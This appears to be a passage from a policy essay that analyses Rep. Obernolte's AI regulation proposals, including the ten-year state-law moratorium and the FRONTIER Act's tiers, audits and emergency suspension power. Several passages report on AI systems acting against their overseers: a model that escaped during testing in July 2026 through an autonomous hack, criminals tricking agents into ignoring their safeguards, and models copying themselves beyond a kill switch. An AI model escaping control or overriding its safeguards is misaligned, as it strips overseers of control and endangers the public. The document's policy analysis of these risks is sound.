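Penalties after the fact work by making companies expect to pay for the damage they do, and companies expect to pay less when victims can't trace that damage to them. If a fault does $10 million of damage each time it occurs, but victims trace it to its maker in only one case out of ten, the maker pays an average of $1 million per case. It then has no financial reason to spend $2 million to avoid $10 million of damage. A court could restore the incentive by awarding $100 million in each traced case, but courts rarely multiply damages by ten.

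Irreversible harm is different because money can replace a stolen sum but not a life. Penalties also stop deterring once the damage is large enough, since a startup worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, whether it causes that much damage or a thousand times more.

The dangers that Obernolte called real in 2023 do not meet these standards well. The victim of a deepfake can sue if they can find out who made it. Foreign propagandists are mostly beyond the reach of American courts, and nobody can say which voters they persuaded. In a surveillance state, the government doing the harm would also be in charge of penalizing it.

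Obernolte's partial answer is that outcome-based rules need not wait for an injury. A regulator can require a tumour detector to find a given share of tumours before any hospital buys it, or recall cars as soon as a fault appears. This works when someone can safely measure the outcome in advance and the maker can still fix the product. The approach fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Some legal scholars have therefore started to look beyond particular uses. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) considers how law might deal with AI's broader risks by regulating it as a technology.

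Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, doubts that this would work either. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) argues that traditional regulation cannot contain AI's risks. Developers cannot predict or explain everything their models do, so testing is unreliable. A regulator might order safeguards to stop an AI agent from emptying millions of bank accounts, but a skilled criminal could trick the model into ignoring them, and an agent might also go wrong on its own.

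Liccardo would have CAISI identify the best safety practices in the industry for each type of risk, and the models that meet them. Developers of those models would get protection from liability under state law for that type of risk. CAISI would raise its standards as the best companies improved. Banks, drug makers and other companies that use AI would remain under their current "outcomes-focused" rules, whatever tools they chose. Liccardo therefore agrees with Obernolte about how to regulate companies that use AI, but not about how to regulate its developers.

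The plan gives companies a strong reason to compete on safety, but CAISI would have to rely on the tests that Liccardo calls unreliable. Identifying the safest of five models is easier than showing that any of them is safe, which helps somewhat. But relying on that comparison is also the plan's main danger, because the safest models available might still be unsafe, and people they injured would have lost their claims under state law.

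### Small bills

Obernolte calls legislating through a series of narrow bills "incrementalism". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation*, he said at an event in December 2024 that it is "foolish to believe that we know enough about AI" to regulate it completely with one bill, so Congress should break the job into "bite-sized pieces". The EU had taken the opposite approach that year by passing a single law, the AI Act.

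He has political reasons too. He told WTOP that getting a few bills signed into law would give the public some confidence that Congress can deal with AI. In a speech that MeriTalk covered, he pointed out that anything substantive needs 60 votes in the Senate, and hence support from both parties. A narrow bill usually gives legislators fewer reasons to vote no.

The argument that Congress knows too little to regulate AI all at once is strong. If Congress had tried to do so in 2022, it would have written a law with little in it about chatbots. But small steps make sense only if Congress keeps taking them, and its record of doing so is poor. Liccardo notes that members have been debating how to protect children online since the late 1990s. In May 2025 Ocasio-Cortez said that Congress had enacted none of the Task Force's proposals, and blamed lobbying by the technology industry, according to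 Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

Some progress came later that month, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law is narrow and targets a specific harm, much as Obernolte recommends. By September 2026 lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that regulation might not come quickly.

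The American Leadership in AI Act, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced on April 27, 2026, is the fullest example of the incremental approach. It combines more than 20 proposals from members of both parties, many based on the Task Force's recommendations. The bill includes voluntary standards and tests, shared research resources, whistleblower protections, and better legal remedies for victims of deepfakes (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). It also includes prize competitions, grants for AI education, and a tax deduction for employers who pay for cybersecurity training (Nextgov/FCW, *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package*, 2026).

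Most of these measures are modest and easy to support, since they mainly fund, study or encourage things. Neither account mentions a general rule on who is liable when AI does harm. The bill would also raise the penalties for fraud and impersonation committed with AI. This makes the punishment depend on the tool, although Obernolte had said existing law already dealt with people who use AI to steal. There may still be a good case for higher penalties, because AI lets one person run thousands of scams at once.

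Putting the small measures into one large bill also gives up some advantages of small bills. A package saves time on the House floor and lets members support each other's ideas, but a dispute over one part can hold up the rest. GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that the House sent this package to seven committees. It was still in committee in September, when LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) listed Obernolte as the only Republican among its five sponsors.

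### State and federal roles, issue by issue

Obernolte would also divide responsibility between Washington and the states in steps. The Task Force had described broader options, including a federal minimum, which states could exceed, and a federal maximum, which they could not. In Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation*, from early 2025, he said that it would be better to take each subject separately and that "we're never going to finish if we don't start." For example, Congress would decide whether states or the federal government should oversee insurers that use AI to set their rates. If it had missed an issue or underestimated how complicated one was, it would pass another bill later.

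This could take a very long time, given how many things states regulate. But state law continues to apply until Congress acts on an issue, so a slow Congress does not leave people unprotected. Obernolte seemed to recognize the value of this in December 2024, when he said that Washington "absolutely cannot" preempt everything because some uses of AI properly belong to the states.

### The ten-year moratorium

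Five months later he supported a proposal that would have removed the safeguard. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (The Markup, 2025, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*).

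The moratorium did fit the principle of regulating outcomes. It exempted requirements that apply equally to other systems doing similar work, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, although the law firm found the exceptions vague. A state's ordinary ban on discrimination would probably have survived. In testimony to the House that May, Thierer, who had proposed a moratorium in 2024, emphasized this point by quoting the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said that the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

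But the ban would have stopped states from writing rules for the cases in which Obernolte himself thinks ordinary law falls short. It covered AI laws on hiring, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. A state could not have enforced a requirement to test résumé software for bias, and no federal law required such tests. At the committee meeting, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, cited California laws against harms for which there was no clear federal protection. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, predicted a "decade-long regulatory vacuum".

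Obernolte replied that the vacuum would not last. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," he told the committee. A week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Members Spar Over 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), he said he would like it to be "months, not years", but that the longer period would motivate everyone to negotiate. It would probably have had the opposite effect. AI companies want a federal law mainly because they dislike following 50 different state laws. Without those laws for ten years, they would have had much less reason to negotiate, and people who wanted stronger rules would have had less to bargain with.

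In February 2026 he gave a different account, calling the moratorium "a messaging amendment" in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He said that he and his colleagues had never expected it to get out of committee, that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, and that he was not surprised when the Senate removed it. He said the message was that states should have a role but that the federal government must "go first" and define the federal and state roles. He had said much the same at a hearing in January, according to IAPP (2026).

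This is partly believable, since he did talk in May 2025 about sending a message. But the moratorium was in the text the committee's chairman released, and the amendment members voted on would have removed it. Obernolte also argued that it complied with the Senate's rules for budget bills, which exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10 Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that he said it was needed to "safeguard" $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI. He would have had little need to explain how the provision could survive the Senate if he expected it to die in committee. The Hill's *Rep. Obernolte (R-CA) discusses L.A. protests and Artificial Intelligence* noted that he was still pushing to keep it in the bill after the House vote. He may well have been surprised by its success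 and then decided to take advantage of it.

Whatever Obernolte expected, the moratorium would have blocked nearly all state AI regulation and left Congress to decide later what states could regulate. His position since then is better. In February 2026, he said that he hoped to avoid another moratorium and that preemption and federal rules should come "at the same time in the same piece of legislation". The draft he released that June combines them and limits preemption to three years, as Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. This avoids a regulatory gap only if the federal rules address the same harms as the state laws they displace.

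## Whether the approach can cover the most powerful models

The hardest case for sectoral regulation is a model that does damage before anyone has put it to use, like the one that escaped during testing in July 2026. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* describes that incident as an autonomous hack involving OpenAI models. The FDA had no authority over that system, and no amount of money or expertise would have given it any.

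Obernolte has tried to address such cases with two pieces of legislation, both written with Lori Trahan. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which turns one part of the draft into a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

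The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on which Obernolte sits, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September, and no vote appears to have followed by the start of December. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. It also has competition, since members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

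### Duties and tiers

Both texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of how people use it. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report, often called a model card, with the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk.

Larger developers must also publish and follow a risk framework, which is a plan for measuring catastrophic risks, protecting the model from theft, responding to incidents, and deciding whether to release the model or use it inside the company. A developer that breaks these rules can owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and the US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in can sue to collect it.

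The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The House's June draft has much the same definition, but it does not count help with cyber weapons.

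The two texts differ on most other points:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue in the previous year | All frontier developers |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Very large developers | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
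| Outside review | Licensed assessor twice a year for large developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; very large ones also need a licensed assessor, who reports at least twice a year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Overseer | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
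| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws it blocks | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Expiry of developer duties and preemption | After three years | None |

The new tiers shift the burden towards the biggest companies. Under the June draft, a company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would have needed a risk framework and two outside reviews a year. The July bill would require only model cards and incident reports from it. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said this would let smaller companies spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape.

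But the tiers leave a gap in the same case that sectoral regulation misses. A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that raised $20 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing would need no risk framework or audit. It would still have to report incidents, and it would need a model card if it released a model. Few companies can spend that much without selling anything, but Congress could easily close the gap by dropping the revenue test.

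The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so that official could not close the gap. Ruling out lower thresholds is a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. A model that takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train may eventually match the ones that worry Congress now.

### What the outside reviewers check

The June draft had the same reviewer judge whether a developer followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The July bill gives the first question to a compliance auditor and the second to a licensed assessor. If a developer promises to test each model with ten questions about chemical weapons, the auditor checks that it asked all ten, while the assessor can point out that ten are far too few. Only very large developers would have to hire an assessor, so a bad plan at a company that is large but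 not very large could pass its audit every year. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans, which should rule out the worst of them.

Even a very large developer might be able to ignore its assessor. It must reply within 14 days with the changes it has made or intends to make, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether they are adequate. But the bill does not clearly oblige the developer to make the changes. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the assessor's influence depends heavily on how strict those rules are. The fines are not enormous for companies this size, either. The smallest company in the top tier spends $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day, and the maximum fine for one violation is about a ninth of that daily amount.

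Within a day of the July bill's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to its standard for acceptable risk, according to the Revolving Door Project. The group said the bill would let AI companies use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether deploying a high-risk model is acceptable. The objection is partly unfair, since a licensed assessor would check the largest companies' judgement. But the standard itself is weak, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

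A model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident that kills 10,000 people, which is an expected toll of ten deaths. If doctors using the model would save 500 lives, the benefits easily outweigh the risk, and the model passes even if a cheap safeguard would remove nine-tenths of the danger. The June draft had the same flaw. A better standard would also require the developer to have taken every precaution worth its cost.

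The group also complained that the bill deals only with catastrophic risks. It does not address a chatbot that harms individual teenagers, for example. Obernolte can answer that other regulators and state law deal with such harms, although no sectoral regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose chatbot. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, conceded that the bill is "not perfect" and called it only a first step.

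The loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections matters because a rule that companies must follow their own plans relies heavily on employees, who are often the first to know when a company has stopped doing so. Under those protections, an employee whose company retaliated against them for reporting a violation could get their job back with double back pay. The American Leadership in AI Act has its own protections, but Congress would have to pass that bill too.

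### Stopping a dangerous model

A safety group said the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill partly addresses this criticism. If a model escaped during testing, its developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control. The June draft allowed 15 days, which is a long time when a system can copy itself or break into other computers.

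Houchin said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The public might still not hear about it, because the incident reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could ask to receive them. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits company names. The first summary would not be due until January 2028.

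The biggest addition is the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after deciding provisionally that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then rule within 30 days. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. A developer that disobeys can owe $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeys deliberately can go to prison for up to ten years.

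This power covers every frontier developer, including the research company with no revenue, and the Secretary can use it before anyone has been hurt. But the Secretary never has to use it, even when an assessor reports an imminent catastrophe. A Secretary who shared President Trump's view that the danger is a hoax would be unlikely to act. Lieu's rival bill relies less on a single official because it would require companies to build a kill switch in advance. But the switch is only useful if somebody decides to press it and the model hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

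Critics who think the bill is too heavy-handed would probably object first to the same power. A Secretary could halt a company's main project on a preliminary judgement, and apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. An administration might use that power against a company it disliked. The bill partly guards against this by barring every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's office mentions recent White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this limit could matter to developers as much as the new power does.

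### State laws

Preemption caused much of the opposition to the June draft. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats all objected within two days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That title overstates the draft's effect, because the draft preserved general state laws and any state rules on how companies sell or use AI. But development and use are hard to separate. A state could have fined a company for offering a chatbot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, but could not have required it to train the model differently.

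Some conservatives objected too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same article reports that the draft would have displaced a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data.

The July bill would probably spare that law, because it blocks only state rules about catastrophic risk and safety incidents and expressly protects state laws on harm to minors. But its preemption is permanent, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists three state laws as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. People who feared a sweeping ban on state laws should therefore prefer the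 July bill, but people who mainly value these three laws should like it less.

Obernolte and Trahan defended preemption in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed about the June draft. They wrote that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is a good reason to have a federal law, but not to block stricter state laws, because a federal minimum would protect people in every state and still let California go further. The real argument for a maximum is the cost of complying with many different laws. Houchin made that argument in June in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), warning that a patchwork of 50 state laws would leave America behind China.

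That cost is smaller for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three laws that the bill targets are similar and apply to companies that can afford lawyers. Congress also benefits from letting states go first. The June draft's audits built on the main innovation in the Illinois legislation, according to IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Permanent preemption would stop states from testing more ideas like this.

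The bill could also leave some developers with no rules on incidents. Its definition of the incident reports that states may not require covers any AI model, but its own reporting duty covers only frontier models. If a smaller developer lost control of a model, apparently neither the federal government nor a state could make it file a safety report. State attorneys general could still sue over violations of the federal rules, but the US attorney general could put those suits on hold by also suing.

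### Whether he has abandoned his earlier position

Obernolte has arguably been consistent. The FDA would still review the pacemaker, and no agency would review the video game. The new duties concern only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines, so it meets his 2023 demand that lawmakers name the harms first. The bill is also a smaller step than the June draft.

The bill also does not create the kind of permit he opposed. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and a contact, and pay a fee, before it builds or runs a frontier model. But the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a proper filing, and a company that fails to file owes only $10,000 a day. The bill requires licences only for assessors.

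The case against him is that the July bill regulates developers and their internal procedures, when he had argued for rules about results. A company that skips a step in its own plan can owe $1 million a day even if nobody is hurt, while a company that follows its plan and releases a model that kills 60 people owes no penalty under the bill for the deaths. The victims' families could sue the company under ordinary state law, but they could sue its assessor only for wilful misconduct. This is close to the reverse of outcome-based regulation and is the kind of rule he criticized Europe for, though it may well be the right choice for disasters that no fine can undo.

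The emergency power is an even clearer change from Obernolte's hub and spoke plan, which gave the central body expertise and left orders to the sectoral regulators. The July bill lets the Commerce Department forbid a company to develop a model, whatever the model's intended use. It also bars sectoral regulators from restricting a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte still wants sectoral regulation for ordinary uses of AI, but he no longer treats it as sufficient for the strongest models.

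He does not appear to have explained this change in public. The op-ed only gives reasons for having a national law instead of state laws. The Institute for Law & AI describes the June draft as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted substantial federal rules and Trahan accepted broad preemption. On that account, he may have accepted the duties simply in exchange for overriding the states.

The July bill makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it strengthened several duties while narrowing the preemption, although he also removed the expiry date. In September 2026 he said that "job one" is requiring companies to have safety plans and follow them, which suggests he wants the duties for their own sake. By that standard, the voluntary White House accord of September 29 is not enough. A company can usually abandon a voluntary promise without paying anything, whereas a large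 developer that ignored its safety plan under the FRONTIER Act could owe up to $1 million a day.
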